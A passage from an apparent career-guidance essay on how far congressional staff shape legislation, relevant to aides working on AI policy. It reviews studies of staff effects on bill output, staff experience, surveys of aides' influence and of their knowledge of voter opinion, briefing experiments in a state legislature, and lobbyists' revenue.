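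This Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors of all three bills will almost certainly have to introduce them in the next one. The timing is fairly good for a new aide. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate to get criticism, and a draft is much easier to change than a bill whose sponsors have already agreed to specific wording to win votes. Someone still has to work out whether CAISI could hire enough evaluators, how a regulator would measure the growth of a model's capabilities, and whether 18 months could be cut to six. Committee counsel will settle most of these questions with the sponsors, but a legislative assistant whose member sits on the right committee can still send them better answers.

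## How much staff change what a House office produces

Payroll records give better evidence than interviews of how much an office's output depends on who works there. They show when an aide leaves one member for another, so a researcher can check whether the first office's output falls and the second's rises. Interviews can't show this effect, because nobody in the office has seen it run with different people.

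In *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, the most thorough attempt of this kind, Kao and Ji (2025) estimate that staff account for roughly 40 percent of the gap in bills between the more and less productive House offices. This is good evidence that staff matter as a group, but much weaker evidence about what a new legislative assistant could do for AI policy.

### The records and the equation

The House publishes its spending every quarter, including what it pays each employee. Kao and Ji used records of 2.9 million payments between 2016 and 2022 to identify 732 representatives and about 15,000 people on their personal staffs. The main analysis uses only the approximately 2,800 staff members who changed offices. It leaves out interns, part-time workers and anyone who stayed less than a year.

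As their main measure of output, Kao and Ji counted the bills that each member "originally cosponsored", meaning bills that carried the member's name from the day of introduction. The average office had 16.3 a quarter. Nothing in the records shows who wrote which bill, so Kao and Ji adapted the mover design, a statistical method that separates people's effects from their workplaces' effects by watching what changes when people switch workplaces. Their equation for an office's output is:

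yⱼₜ = Σᵢ αᵢmᵢⱼₜ + γⱼ + τₜ + εⱼₜ

In words, office output equals the sum of the staff effects, plus an office effect, a time effect and an error.

- yⱼₜ is the number of bills from office j in quarter t.
- αᵢ is the staff effect of person i, the number of bills that person adds per quarter in any office. The term mᵢⱼₜ equals 1 if the person works in office j that quarter and 0 otherwise, so the sum covers only the people then on the staff.
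- γⱼ is the office effect, which covers everything about the office that stays the same, such as the representative's own ability and interests.
- τₜ is the time effect, which covers whatever raises or lowers output across the whole House in a given quarter, such as an election.
- εⱼₜ is the error, the part of the output that the other terms do not explain.

In a hypothetical example, one aide works in office A for three years and then in office B for one, and nobody else moves. While the aide is in A, A averages 20 bills a quarter and B averages 10. After the move, A averages 16 and B averages 14. The aide's effect is therefore 4 bills a quarter, and the office effects are 16 for A and 10 for B.

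Over the four years, A averages 19 bills a quarter and B averages 11, a gap of 8. The aide added 4 bills a quarter to A for three years and to B for one year, which raised A's four-year average by 3 and B's by 1. So staff account for 2 of the 8 bills, or 25 percent of the gap, and the offices account for the other 6.

Now suppose that output also fell by 2 bills in every House office in the last year. A would drop to 14, and B would rise only to 12. The time effect, measured from offices where nobody moved, accounts for this fall, so the aide's effect is still 4. In the real data thousands of moves overlap, so Kao and Ji had to estimate all the effects together.

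In this example, some of A's remaining 16 bills may be the work of a legislative director who never leaves. The equation can't separate that person's effect from the representative's, so it attributes those bills to the office. For this reason, Kao and Ji think their main estimate understates the staff share.

### How large the staff share is

Kao and Ji split the offices into those above and below the median output, then calculated how much of the gap between the two groups came from staff. They used both ordinary linear regression and a Bayesian model. The Bayesian model assumes that staff effects follow a common distribution, which keeps it from estimating huge effects for individual staffers based on a few unusual quarters.

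| Originally cosponsored bills | Staff share, linear | Staff share, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| All those introduced | 49% | 37% |
| Those leaving committee | 20–25% | 44% |
| Those passing the House | 20–25% | 44% |
| Those becoming law | about 40% | 53% |

For bills introduced, the 95 percent interval runs from 42 to 59 percent in the linear estimate and from 34 to 41 percent in the Bayesian one. The two intervals don't quite overlap, so the choice of method matters at least as much as chance does. When Kao and Ji added staff who never moved, the Bayesian estimate rose to 63 percent. That estimate assumes their effects follow the same distribution as the movers', although movers have longer careers and more often work on legislation.

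The data can't really show whether members' personal aides matter less in committee. The linear estimates are low in the middle of the process, but their intervals are very wide (3 to 42 percent for the lowest), and the Bayesian estimates show no such dip. Kao and Ji explain the low estimates by saying that committee staff and party leaders take over at that point, and that personal aides become useful again when a bill has to get through the Senate and past the president. This is plausible, and it fits the 2022 privacy bill, where committee staff led the drafting.

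The evidence on important bills is even shakier. For these, Kao and Ji used the Legislative Effectiveness Score, which the Center for Effective Lawmaking, a university research group, calculates from how far each member's bills get, with extra weight for major ones. In their text, Kao and Ji attribute roughly 40 percent of the differences in this score to staff, but an appendix table that should contain the same estimate lists 14 percent, with an interval that includes zero. The Bayesian estimate is 29 percent.

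### When the effect starts and stops

If the staff effects are real, they should appear when an aide arrives and disappear when the aide leaves. Kao and Ji tested this by estimating each aide's effect from odd-numbered quarters and comparing it with office output in even-numbered ones. Before a move, an aide's estimated effect was unrelated to the new office's output. A relationship appeared in the quarter of the move and stayed fairly steady afterwards.

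A new aide can hardly research a problem, get legal text drafted and find partners for it within a few weeks, so part of the immediate jump probably comes from adding the member's name to bills that other offices have already written. That may take only a phone call.

Kao and Ji could find no remaining effect of an aide on the office they had left, even in the quarter of departure. They conclude that staff influence output through their daily work and don't lastingly change how the office runs. An AI law would outlast the aide who worked on it, but this result gives aides no reason to expect that their influence will keep an office producing good technology bills after they leave.

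### Who accounts for the staff share

A few staffers account for most of the staff effect. In the Bayesian estimate, the average staffer adds 1.39 bills a quarter and the average representative adds 14.22. The median staffer adds about 0.005, or one bill every 54 years. On the same figures, about 95 percent of staff are below the average, while the top 1 percent each add 12 or more bills a quarter, nearly as many as a typical representative.

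Many of the staff with effects near zero are schedulers, press aides and caseworkers, since only about a quarter of personal staff work on legislation at any one time. The extremes also depend on Kao and Ji's assumption that effects follow a log-normal distribution, which allows a few enormous effects but rules out negative ones, such as an aide slowing the office down. The staff share is less sensitive to this assumption, and is 43 percent with a normal distribution.

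Kao and Ji also let each person's effect vary with job title. Legislative correspondents, legislative assistants and legislative directors had effects three to four times as large as those of people in other jobs. This is the most encouraging result in the study for legislative assistants, who seem to add about as much to the count as the directors who supervise them. The estimate for correspondents is very uncertain, probably because some only answer mail while others help draft bills. The job title multiplies a person's own effect, so somebody who adds almost nothing in another job would still add very little as a legislative assistant.

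Chiefs of staff had only 0.3 times the effect of the other jobs. Kao and Ji suggest that chiefs have too many other duties to give legislation much attention. They also found that offices with a larger share of managers produced fewer bills. These findings don't show that chiefs have little power over policy, because a chief who tells an aide to drop three weak bills and concentrate on a good one reduces the number of bills but may well improve the result.

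In another version of the model, staff are close substitutes for one another, so it makes little difference whether an office has one outstanding aide or several fairly good ones with the same total skill. Staff and representatives are much poorer substitutes for each other. A strong aide therefore adds more under an effective member, which supports the advice to choose the member carefully. Offices already seem to hire with this in mind, since Kao and Ji simulated about 10 million swaps of legislative staff between offices and found only 897 that would have benefited both offices.

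Kao and Ji also found that offices whose staff had more varied careers before Congress produced more bills. But going from the first to the third quartile of variety added only about 0.05 bills a quarter. Any large advantage from hiring engineers or scientists would have to be in the quality of the bills, which Kao and Ji did not measure.

### What the percentages measure

The 40 percent figure is the share of the difference between House offices that staff explain, not the share of legislation they write. If staff wrote every word of every bill but all offices had equally good staff, the figure would be zero. For someone choosing a career, the difference between offices is arguably more useful to know, since taking a job can only change the quality of one office's staff.

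The count also includes many bills that the office did not write. At 16.3 bills a quarter each, 435 offices would originally cosponsor about 28,000 bills a year, but Kao and Ji put the total for Congress at a little over 10,000, so the same bill must often count for several offices. A bill requiring AI companies to report serious incidents that took six months to draft counts as much as a messaging bill that the member agreed to support that morning.

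A person's estimated effect includes anything that follows them from office to office. If a lobbyist brings draft bills to the same aide in each new job, the lobbyist's ideas count toward the aide's estimated effect. An aide who keeps in touch with good AI researchers would get credit for their ideas too, and probably deserves some of it. The estimates also reflect willingness, not just ability, so an office that puts its effort into helping constituents will look unproductive however capable its people are.

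None of the estimates is specific to junior staff or to work on AI. The main results come from movers, who were relatively experienced. Their House careers averaged about 15 quarters, compared with 8 for people who never moved. Only the rough comparison of job titles separates the effect of a legislative assistant from that of more senior staff. Kao and Ji did not sort bills by subject, so an aide who transformed an office's work on AI without changing its total output would have no measured effect. They also studied only personal offices in the House, not the Senate or committee staff.

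### Whether something else changes when staff move

The estimates are only right if staff moves are unrelated to other changes in an office's output. A tendency for good aides to work for productive members doesn't bias them, because the office effect absorbs any permanent difference between offices. But suppose a member decides in January to become the party's leading voice on AI, hires an experienced aide in February and has introduced ten new bills by June. The equation would attribute the increase to the aide, even though the member's decision may have caused it.

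McCrain (2020), in *Labor Markets, Policymaking, and Representation in Congress*, found that staff with more skills and experience choose offices where the member's seat is safer and the chance to influence policy is greater. Offices that spend more of their money on policy also have more skilled staff. So if an office gains a safer seat or a stronger interest in policy partway through the period, good aides may arrive just as its output was going to rise anyway.

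Promotions add to the problem because people mostly change offices to move up, former staffers told Kao and Ji. A legislative correspondent in one office who becomes a legislative assistant in another may add more bills because the new job allows it. The basic equation gives each person a single effect for the whole career, so it can't separate the person's effect from the job's.

The timing results address part of this worry. Kao and Ji found no trend before aides moved, and they should have found one if aides were already improving steadily before a stronger office hired them, or if offices were already improving when aides joined. But they can't rule out the possibility that a member changed priorities and staff in the same quarter.

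To address such sudden changes, they tried instrumental variables, a technique that replaces the actual moves with those that outside events would predict. They used two predictors:

- When a representative loses an election, the staff often go to another office from the same state.
- Staff are more likely to move between two offices that have often exchanged people before, especially when the destination has vacancies.

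Neither should depend on how good a particular aide is. The staff share came out at 85.5 percent, about twice the main estimate.

This figure deserves almost no weight. The standard version of the technique gave an interval about 300 percentage points wide. Kao and Ji then used machine learning to predict the moves, which reduced the margin of error but left it large, and they treat the result only as a rough check on whether the main estimate is too high or too low. In their simpler prediction model, where people already worked was by far the strongest predictor of where they would work next, so the outside events explained only a small part of who worked where. The test gives no sign that the main estimate is too high, but it is so imprecise that it could easily miss an overestimate.

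### How far staff change a bill's politics

Kao and Ji also estimated how much staff affect whether an office's bills are liberal or conservative. They used DW-NOMINATE, a system that places members and bills on scales according to who votes with whom. On its main scale, from liberal to conservative, representatives account for about 70 percent of the differences between offices and staff for about 30 percent.

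Within each party, the staff share is minus 22 percent, which means staff counteract their members and make bills less extreme. Yvette Clarke, the New York Democrat who asked about outside auditors at the 2022 privacy hearing, writes some of the most liberal bills in the House by this estimate, while her staff are close to the middle of Democratic staff. Kao and Ji suggest that aides can be more moderate because they don't face voters.

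This moderating effect may not be real. When Kao and Ji estimated the bills' positions from their cosponsors, the share within parties shrank to about minus 4 percent, with an interval that included zero. Their main method also covers only bills that got a recorded vote. When they compared the resulting scores for members with how those members vote, they found no relationship for Democrats on the left-right scale.

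DW-NOMINATE also has a second scale, for disagreements that don't follow the usual left-right divide. Staff explain 78 percent of the differences between offices on this scale. Kao and Ji conclude that staff have the most influence on less partisan issues, and they suggest that new staffers work on those. This would be good news for people interested in AI, because Democrats and Republicans have sponsored several AI bills together. But political scientists struggle to interpret the second scale, and Kao and Ji did not test whether AI bills fall on it.

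### Experienced staff, and staff who work for two members

Other researchers have mostly studied staff experience. An early paper by McCrain found that House members with more experienced staff were more effective. Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues later compared members' effectiveness scores from 1997 to 2013 with how long their legislative staff had worked in Congress. They found that the benefit of experienced staff for the average member was small and could easily have been due to chance (*How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking*, 2018).

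Committee chairs benefited much more. For them, about seven and a half more years of combined staff experience was associated with one more point on the score, roughly equivalent to steering one more major bill into law. Members in their first two terms benefited too. For a new member, five more years of combined experience was associated with an 11 percent higher score, though the interval runs from just above zero to 21 percent. The benefit faded by the third term, presumably because members had learned the job themselves.

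For most other members, combined staff experience, the number of legislative staff and the amount spent on them made no clear difference. But members who did not chair a committee scored about 14 percent higher when their longest-serving legislative aide had five more years of experience. An office therefore seems to gain more from keeping one veteran than from hiring several newcomers.

Crosson and colleagues argue that their results can't simply reflect keen legislators hiring experienced people, because they compare each member with the same member at other times. This deals well with permanent differences between members, but not with a member who becomes keener on legislation and hires a veteran in the same year. The separate results for new members lack this protection, since most of those members don't appear often enough to compare with themselves. A new member who hires an experienced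 aide may have been more serious about lawmaking from the start.

Committees show a similar pattern. Ommundsen (2023), in *The Institution's Knowledge*, found that Senate committees whose staff had more years of experience were more effective at legislating. But this correlation could arise partly because capable staff stay longer on committees that get things done.

Another approach is to study staff who move between offices. In *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, Montgomery and Nyhan linked two members if the same person had worked for both within the past three Congresses, then tested whether linked members were more alike than their seniority, party and positions would predict. The study covered seven Congresses, beginning in 1997.

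Members who had shared a senior aide, such as a chief of staff or legislative director, were slightly more alike in effectiveness. If one member's score rose by one point, about the size of the average score, the model predicted that the score of a member linked only to them would rise by 0.043 points. When Montgomery and Nyhan also counted policy aides such as legislative assistants, the figure fell to 0.013, too small to distinguish from zero. Policy aides did seem to matter for voting, since members linked by senior or policy staff voted a little more alike than expected, while links through senior staff alone made no difference.

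Some of the similarity may exist because members hire from offices like their own. Montgomery and Nyhan tested this by looking at members who would later share a senior aide but had not yet done so. These members were not reliably more alike, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the main one.

### Offices that lose staff

Members choose whom to hire, which complicates all this research. But a rule change in 1995 took staff away from some members regardless of what they wanted. Since 1979, the House had let certain caucuses (groups of members with a shared interest) use official money and office space to employ full-time staff. The new Republican majority ended this within days of taking over.

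*Congressional capacity and the abolition of legislative service organizations* (2018) compares the leaders of these caucuses with similar members of their own parties, before and after the abolition. The leaders became less effective relative to their colleagues. The researcher's summary for LegBranch, *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker*, gives the example of the Democratic Study Group. Its leaders had been considerably better than other Democrats at getting bills out of committee, but they lost much of that advantage when they lost the staff.

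This is probably the best evidence that losing staff makes members less effective, because members did not choose to give the staff up. But the leaders also lost office space and official status, and the House was changing in many other ways that year. The staff had supplied research to whole groups of members, so their work was more like a committee staffer's than that of an aide in one member's office.

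Ordinary turnover is harder to interpret. *Deep Bench*, a University of Maryland doctoral dissertation, found that House offices with unusually high staff turnover were less active and less successful at legislating. The turnover could well cause this, but ambitious aides may also leave offices that get little done. McCrain's findings about how staff choose jobs make that likely.

### Why the results differ

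Much of the apparent disagreement between Kao and Ji's 40 percent and the small or missing effects in the other studies arises because the studies measured different things. Kao and Ji estimated how much particular people matter, whatever makes them good at the job, while Crosson and colleagues estimated how much years of service matter. Two aides who have each spent five years in Congress can differ enormously in ability. The two studies mostly agree about staff experience, because Kao and Ji also tested it directly and could not detect any benefit, although representatives clearly improved with time.

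The measured outcomes also differ. An aide can raise the number of bills by drafting more or finding more to cosponsor. The effectiveness score counts only bills the member sponsors and gives more weight to those that advance. Whether a bill advances depends heavily on committee chairs and party leaders. An experienced aide to a chair can use the chair's power to schedule markups, which an ordinary member doesn't have.

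Power has also moved away from ordinary members since the 1990s. Crosson, Furnas and colleagues (2021), in *Partisan Competition and the Decline in Legislative Capacity among Congressional Offices*, found that the typical House office spent 27.1 percent of its budget on legislative staff in 1995 and 1996, but only 18.3 percent in 2013 and 2014. The share fell in both parties' offices. They favor the explanation that party leaders now settle most major policy, so members gain less from employing policy experts and spend more of their budgets on constituent service and communications. This would help explain why extra legislative staff do so little for the average member's effectiveness.

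The tiny effect in Montgomery and Nyhan's study is close to what Kao and Ji's results would predict. Montgomery and Nyhan assumed that aides have a lasting influence on their former offices, and then looked for similarities between the old office and the new one. If an aide's influence ends when the aide leaves, it won't make the two offices similar, even if the aide is making a big difference in the new one.

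The effect of chiefs of staff is less clear. Kao and Ji found that they add little to the number of bills, while Montgomery and Nyhan found that senior rather than junior staff affect whether a member's bills advance. Both findings can be true if junior aides produce the bills and senior aides negotiate their way through the House. *Deep Bench* found a similar pattern in committees, where policy aides were important in getting major bills out of committee, but better-connected senior staff were essential to getting them passed. It also found that members consider an aide's network when they assign the most important subjects, often more than length of service.

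The evidence that a legislative assistant could produce an AI bill is therefore stronger than the evidence that they could get Congress to pass it. Their chances look best if they work for a committee chair or a new member who is still learning the job, and if they stay long enough to become the office's veteran. Few aides stay that long; Kao and Ji put the average stay in Congress at just over two years.

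## Whose priorities staff carry

A skilled aide might help a member write twice as many farm bills and have no effect on AI policy. Someone who takes the job to influence AI policy needs to know whether an aide can get a member to work on AI, or change the member's view of it, when that wouldn't have happened anyway.

An aide can change how a member spends time more easily than the member's positions. A senator who dislikes regulation is unlikely to support licenses for AI companies just because an aide favors them. But the same senator has no fixed view on hundreds of technical questions and has time for only a few of them. Even an aide who agrees with the senator about everything can influence which ones the senator takes up.

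### Two accounts of what staff do

Political scientists disagree about how much room staff have. In one account, aides get ahead by being loyal, so they recommend whatever the member would choose with more time to think. In the other, aides have ideas of their own and enough freedom to pursue them. Michael Malbin's *Unelected Representatives* (1980), based on fieldwork in Congress in the 1970s, found that some aides were faithful stand-ins for their members but many others shaped legislation on their own initiative. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, describe both accounts and lean towards the second. They rely partly on Montgomery and Nyhan's evidence that members who share senior aides behave alike, though that effect was very small.

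Both accounts try to address what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which one person (the principal) hands work to another (the agent) who knows more about it and may want something different. A House member with about 15 staff can't sit in on every meeting or read every draft. If an aide summarized one side of an argument badly, or didn't mention an expert who disagrees, the member might never find out.

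But members have strong defenses. They can fire an aide at will and insist on approving letters and bills before these leave the office. If an aide misrepresents them, an annoyed colleague or constituent will often tell them. They also hire people who agree with them. In Hagedorn's survey of congressional staff (*Taking the Lead*, 2015), 45 percent placed themselves and their boss at the same point on a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative.

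When offices hire staff who already agree with them, the two accounts are hard to tell apart. If a senator who worries about AI hires an aide who worries about AI, and the office then produces an AI bill, either the senator or the aide could be the reason. Without that aide, the senator might well have hired another who shared the worry. An aide is more likely to change the agenda in an office that has no view on AI, but such an office has less reason to hire someone because they are interested in AI.

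### Where offices get their ideas

Hagedorn, who had worked in the Senate for seven years, used the survey and interviews in five members' offices to study where policy ideas come from. In the winter of 2013 to 2014, the survey went to nearly 5,000 current staff who handled policy, and 9 percent gave usable answers. Adding 83 former staff, whom Hagedorn reached through acquaintances, brought the sample to about 530. Nearly a third of respondents worked for committees, but the interviews covered only personal offices.

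About 350 people answered the main questions, each with their own top issue in mind.

| Share of staff answering | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Most of the time | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involved in bringing new policy ideas to the member | 3% | 8% | 23% | 32% | 34% |
| Presented a new idea or direction in the past year | 7% | 11% | 29% | 33% | 20% |
| Member took the advice on new ideas and acted on it | 3% | 5% | 27% | 61% | 4% |

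Roughly two-thirds said the member usually acted on their ideas. This is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because an aide who knows the boss well will mostly suggest things the boss is likely to accept. The first account therefore predicts a high success rate too. Hagedorn also concedes that some of the answers were awkwardly worded, and it is unclear what "always" presenting a new idea would mean.

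Few staff admitted to defying their member. Hagedorn asked how often in the past year they had done four things, such as cosponsoring a bill against the member's preferences. The average was 0.68 on a combined scale from 0 to 16. Staff have good reason to hide such behavior, even in an anonymous survey. But voicing disagreement with the member on a policy is much safer to admit, and 51 percent said they had rarely or never done that either.

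About 41 percent of staff said they had come to Congress for a reason larger than themselves, usually to make a positive difference. Once Hagedorn accounted for other factors, they did no more to set the agenda than other staff, which should worry recruits whose main qualification is their concern about AI. Staff with wider contacts, especially in both parties, did more to set the agenda. Staff of long-serving members did less, perhaps because those members had learned to come up with ideas themselves.

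The five offices Hagedorn visited in November 2013 differed widely in how much influence staff had. In one Senate office, aides could introduce bills and sign letters before the senator had seen them, though nearly all the ideas came from constituents. In another, every proposal went through several layers of senior staff, and aides felt they had little freedom. A third senator supplied most of the ideas and left staff to develop them, but even a legislative correspondent with a year's experience could take a proposal straight to the senator. One of the two House members encouraged ideas from staff and checked everything before it went out. The other took most ideas from outside groups, and the staff had no time to offer their own.

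Friends and former colleagues of Hagedorn ran many of these offices, so the offices are not a random sample. But they show that two legislative assistants with the same title and salary can have very different amounts of freedom, so a job candidate should ask how an office approves ideas.

Some of the staff said in later conversations that they had more leeway on complex subjects that didn't interest the member. AI is such a subject in many offices. But a member who doesn't care about a subject is also unlikely to spend time on it, call other members about it or trade a favor for it, so an aide with this leeway may write an AI bill that nobody pushes.

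### How well senior staff know the voters

An aide who can't appeal to the member's own interest in AI can appeal to the voters' interest, but that depends on knowing what the voters think. In August 2016 Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed the most senior policy staff in every House and Senate office, mostly chiefs of staff and legislative directors. They got 101 responses from 91 offices, a rate of 9.6 percent. Democratic offices supplied 54 percent of the sample but employed 43 percent of such staff.

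The staff guessed what share of their constituents supported five policies: background checks on gun sales, limits on carbon dioxide, repeal of the Affordable Care Act, infrastructure spending and a higher minimum wage. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues compared the guesses with estimates of support in each state or district based on large national polls.

Staff guessed poorly on all five issues. Ninety-one percent underestimated support for background checks, and 78 percent underestimated support for carbon limits. Every Democratic staffer underestimated support for repealing the health law, while nearly every Republican staffer overestimated it. Staff with more years in Congress did no better, and an expected close election made little difference. Yet more than 80 percent of these staff said constituents' opinions or messages were very or extremely important in their advice.

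Staff tended to think that voters agreed with them. Those who supported a policy estimated public support for it to be 17 to 36 percentage points higher, depending on the issue, than those who opposed it. This suggests that staff could shift a member's priorities without being disloyal. An aide who believes the district is frightened of AI will say so, and the member may act on it. The aide could easily be wrong, and people who took the job because AI frightens them are probably more prone to this mistake than most.

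Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups made larger errors about public opinion, but those groups may simply work with offices that already see the public that way. To test for cause and effect, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked staff to imagine that their office had received letters about a bill, and randomly varied who the writers were. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62 percent of staff thought the letters were very or somewhat representative of constituents. That fell to 34 percent when the writers were ordinary constituents and 29 percent when they were members of a nonprofit citizens' group. At most 36 staff saw each version, and the letters were imaginary. Still, the result suggests that if AI safety groups try to influence Congress through letter campaigns, an AI company's employees might get a better hearing.

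### The 45 percent who gained a "new perspective"

According to the paper's introduction, about 45 percent of senior staff in the same survey had changed their opinion about legislation after a group gave their member a campaign contribution.

Few aides would admit, if asked directly, that talking with a campaign contributor had changed how they saw a policy, so Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues used a list experiment. Staff read a list of people and groups and reported how many had given them a new perspective on a policy before Congress, without saying which. Half the staff, chosen at random, saw four items: a business representative, a union representative, and a legislative staffer from each party. The other half saw the same four plus a group that had contributed to their member's campaign.

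Random assignment should make the two halves alike, so on average they should agree with the same number of the four ordinary items. Any excess in the half with the longer list must come from the fifth, sensitive item. Staff with the short list agreed with 2.84 items on average, and staff with the long list agreed with 3.30. The difference, 0.454 before rounding, means that the sensitive item was true of about 45 percent of staff.

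The estimate is extremely rough because it rests on so few people. Its standard error is 0.27, so the 95 percent interval runs from slightly below zero to about 98 percent. The question was also milder than the introduction makes it sound. An aide can gain a new perspective from a conversation without changing position, and nothing in the question linked the new perspective to a contribution. The group may have taught the aide something useful in a meeting that would have happened anyway.

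There is better evidence that contributions help a group get a meeting. In Kalla and Broockman (2015), a political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet with some of its members who were campaign donors. It randomly chose whether to tell each office that they were donors. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues cite the result as evidence that contributions make senior staff more likely to meet with a group.

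The short list may be more useful to a prospective aide than the 45 percent figure. Senior staff said that, on average, nearly three of the four ordinary kinds of conversation on it had given them a new perspective within the past year. That openness is encouraging for a junior aide who can teach them about AI, but AI companies' lobbyists can take advantage of it too.

### An experiment with briefings

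None of the survey evidence shows whether legislators behave differently when they learn more about a bill. The closest test is Zelizer's *Legislating while Learning* (2018), for which he randomly assigned staff briefings in a Southern state legislature. Zelizer, then a doctoral student, gave the briefings himself while working for the legislature's Veterans Caucus, a group of members interested in veterans' affairs. He said in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) that he had offered to work as an unpaid intern.

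In 2015 Zelizer prepared one-page reports on 16 bills to help veterans. Each report explained the current law, the problem, the proposed change and the cost. He met 76 of the 99 members of the lower house for about 15 minutes each and briefed each one on four of the bills, picked at random. This gave him 304 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing and 912 without.

Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1 percent of the others, a difference of 5.4 points (95 percent interval about 1 to 10). At that rate, it took around 20 briefings to win one cosponsor. The effect was about the same for bills that reached the floor. Every legislator would have heard of those bills, so the briefings probably did more than tell people that a bill existed.

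Briefings could also reduce support for a bill. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports that legislators who had heard about a serious drafting error in one bill were 17 points less likely to vote for it, even though the sponsor had corrected the error by then. Zelizer singled out this one bill afterwards, so the result could be a fluke.

The briefings worked mainly on legislators who were already inclined to agree with the bill's sponsor, which Zelizer measured by how many of the sponsor's other bills they had cosponsored. Among legislators who had cosponsored an average number, briefings raised the cosponsorship rate from 5.1 to 10.7 percent. They made little difference among those who had cosponsored few. A past record of supporting veterans' bills did not clearly matter. If the same holds in Congress, an aide could interest a member who had never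 worked on AI in an AI bill, provided it came from someone the member usually supports.

Some of the effect spread to other legislators. Most members shared an office suite with a colleague, who also became more likely to cosponsor the bill. The effect on the colleague was about 60 percent as large as the effect on the member Zelizer had briefed. LSE's *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (2019) explains that such influence is usually hard to measure because legislators who take advice from one another tend to agree already. Choosing whom to brief at random avoids this problem. In Congress, Christian Fong studied members who joined a committee mid-session. Colleagues who had often cosponsored their bills then voted with them about four more times over the session on that committee's subjects. An aide who persuades a committee member may therefore also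 sway a few of other members' votes.

Effects on AI bills in Congress would probably be smaller. Zelizer's legislators worked part-time with few staff, and the briefings covered a popular subject for which nobody had registered a lobbyist. Members of Congress have far more sources of information, so one more briefing should add less. Zelizer also expects smaller effects on prominent or contested issues. He briefed legislators on bills that somebody else had already written, and adding a name to a bill is much easier than making its subject a priority.

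### Whether it matters who gives the briefing

Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016 with a second briefer, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues and knew many of the legislators. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) compares this advocate with the staffer. Both gave the same information in person. Legislators cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills the staffer had explained, 13.5 percent of those the advocate had explained, and 16.3 percent of the rest.

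This result probably overstates the staffer's effect, because by chance the staffer's briefings more often covered two very popular bills. After Camp and colleagues adjusted for this, the staffer's effect fell to 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1, so it may have been zero. The advocate's effect was minus 1.2 points. The gap between the two effects is too uncertain to establish that legislators trust staff more, although Camp and colleagues suggest that they do.

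Three more experiments with professional lobbyists for colleges in a Northern state also found no effect. The lobbyists sent research on education funding to about 200 legislators each time and counted who tweeted in support. Hardly anyone did, with or without the research. These efforts came late, when the proposals were largely settled, and lobbyists may do better while the text is still being drafted.

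Research briefs can at least change what legislators say. In a trial that the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes, state legislators who received briefs about COVID-19 produced 24 percent more social media posts that used the language of research on the disease. However, such posts commit legislators to very little.

### How congressional staff use science

In Congress, scientific evidence often arrives after the party has taken a position. For *Exploring the Self-Perceived Role of Senior Legislative Staffers in Decision-Making*, Kirshenbaum (2024) interviewed 26 current and former senior staff between March and September 2022, 15 from Democratic offices and 11 from Republican ones. All had drafted science legislation, and Kirshenbaum asked them where they would look for information on climate change, genetically modified organisms and PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial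 chemicals.

On issues they had worked on, staff of both parties usually started with their party leaders' position and then often looked for evidence to support it. One Democrat recalled searching for experts who would back the party's line, even when colleagues were stretching the facts. A Republican said that "politics drove decision making more than actual evidence." Some staff found this frustrating but saw little opportunity to argue for anything else.

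After their party, congressional staff turned to committee staff, government agencies and industry lobbyists. Universities ranked lower, and staff were most likely to consult academics from the member's own state. Several staff thought that scientists didn't understand Congress or expected data to settle political questions. Staff valued lobbyists partly because good ones had followed an issue for years and remembered what Congress had already tried. Cuts to committee staff have made such knowledge scarcer inside Congress.

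Staff with less than three years in Congress tended to turn to the internet, agencies and the Congressional Research Service for information, while the longest-serving relied on colleagues, committee staff and industry lobbyists. An AI company's lobbyist may therefore have more influence with a veteran aide than with a new one.

Kirshenbaum, a former Senate aide, recruited participants through personal contacts, and many said they would not have talked to anyone else. Most were recalling jobs they had held under earlier administrations. Their descriptions of their own habits may also be inaccurate, though they had little reason to invent such an unflattering account.

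These findings favor AI specialists joining the staff over sending in advice from a university. A colleague who understands how AI models work is the kind of source that experienced staff say they trust. Specialists can probably make the most use of that trust on questions where party leaders haven't taken a position, such as how a regulator should measure a model's capabilities. Once leaders have chosen a side, an aide may spend more time finding evidence for the party's position than testing it.

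### What lobbyists' earnings show

80,000 Hours infers the influence of current staff partly from a study of lobbyists who once worked for a senator. Around the time the senator left office, their revenue fell abruptly by an average of 24 percent, or about $182,000 a year for the median lobbyist, and it stayed lower.

This is good evidence that clients pay for the connection to the senator. A lobbyist knows as much about procedure and policy after a senator retires as before, so revenue wouldn't drop suddenly if clients were paying only for expertise. But the lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue, which suggests that clients were also paying for much else.

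The study doesn't show whether clients' money bought a changed vote, a meeting, or an early warning of what the senator would do. Some political scientists think lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research and drafts. A client could find that worth paying for even if the senator's views never changed. The state lobbyists' briefings failed, which is another reason not to assume that lobbyists with access persuade legislators.

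80,000 Hours also cites a finding that the side with more former officials among its lobbyists won 63 percent of policy disputes. But a side that can afford more of them probably also has more money and allies, and sides with more high-level allies in government, such as the White House or party leaders, won 78 percent. 80,000 Hours also argues that some lobbying firms have paid six-figure bonuses to employees who were about to join the staff of congressional leaders. The firms evidently expected something in return, but it might have been only goodwill and a returned phone call.

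A serving senior aide probably has at least as much access to the senator as a former one, but it is less certain what the aide can do with it. A lobbyist is paid to promote a client's priorities and can try another senator if one won't listen. The senator employs the aide to promote the senator's own priorities, and can dismiss an aide who keeps raising an unwelcome subject. Fellows whose salaries come from outside groups are partly in both positions, which is one reason critics object to them.

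## How a civil servant works on AI rules, standards and tests

An official in a federal agency can sometimes change the rules for AI companies without waiting for Congress, because Congress has already given the agency that power. In October 2022, for example, the Commerce Department cut off most sales of the best American AI chips to China without a vote in Congress.

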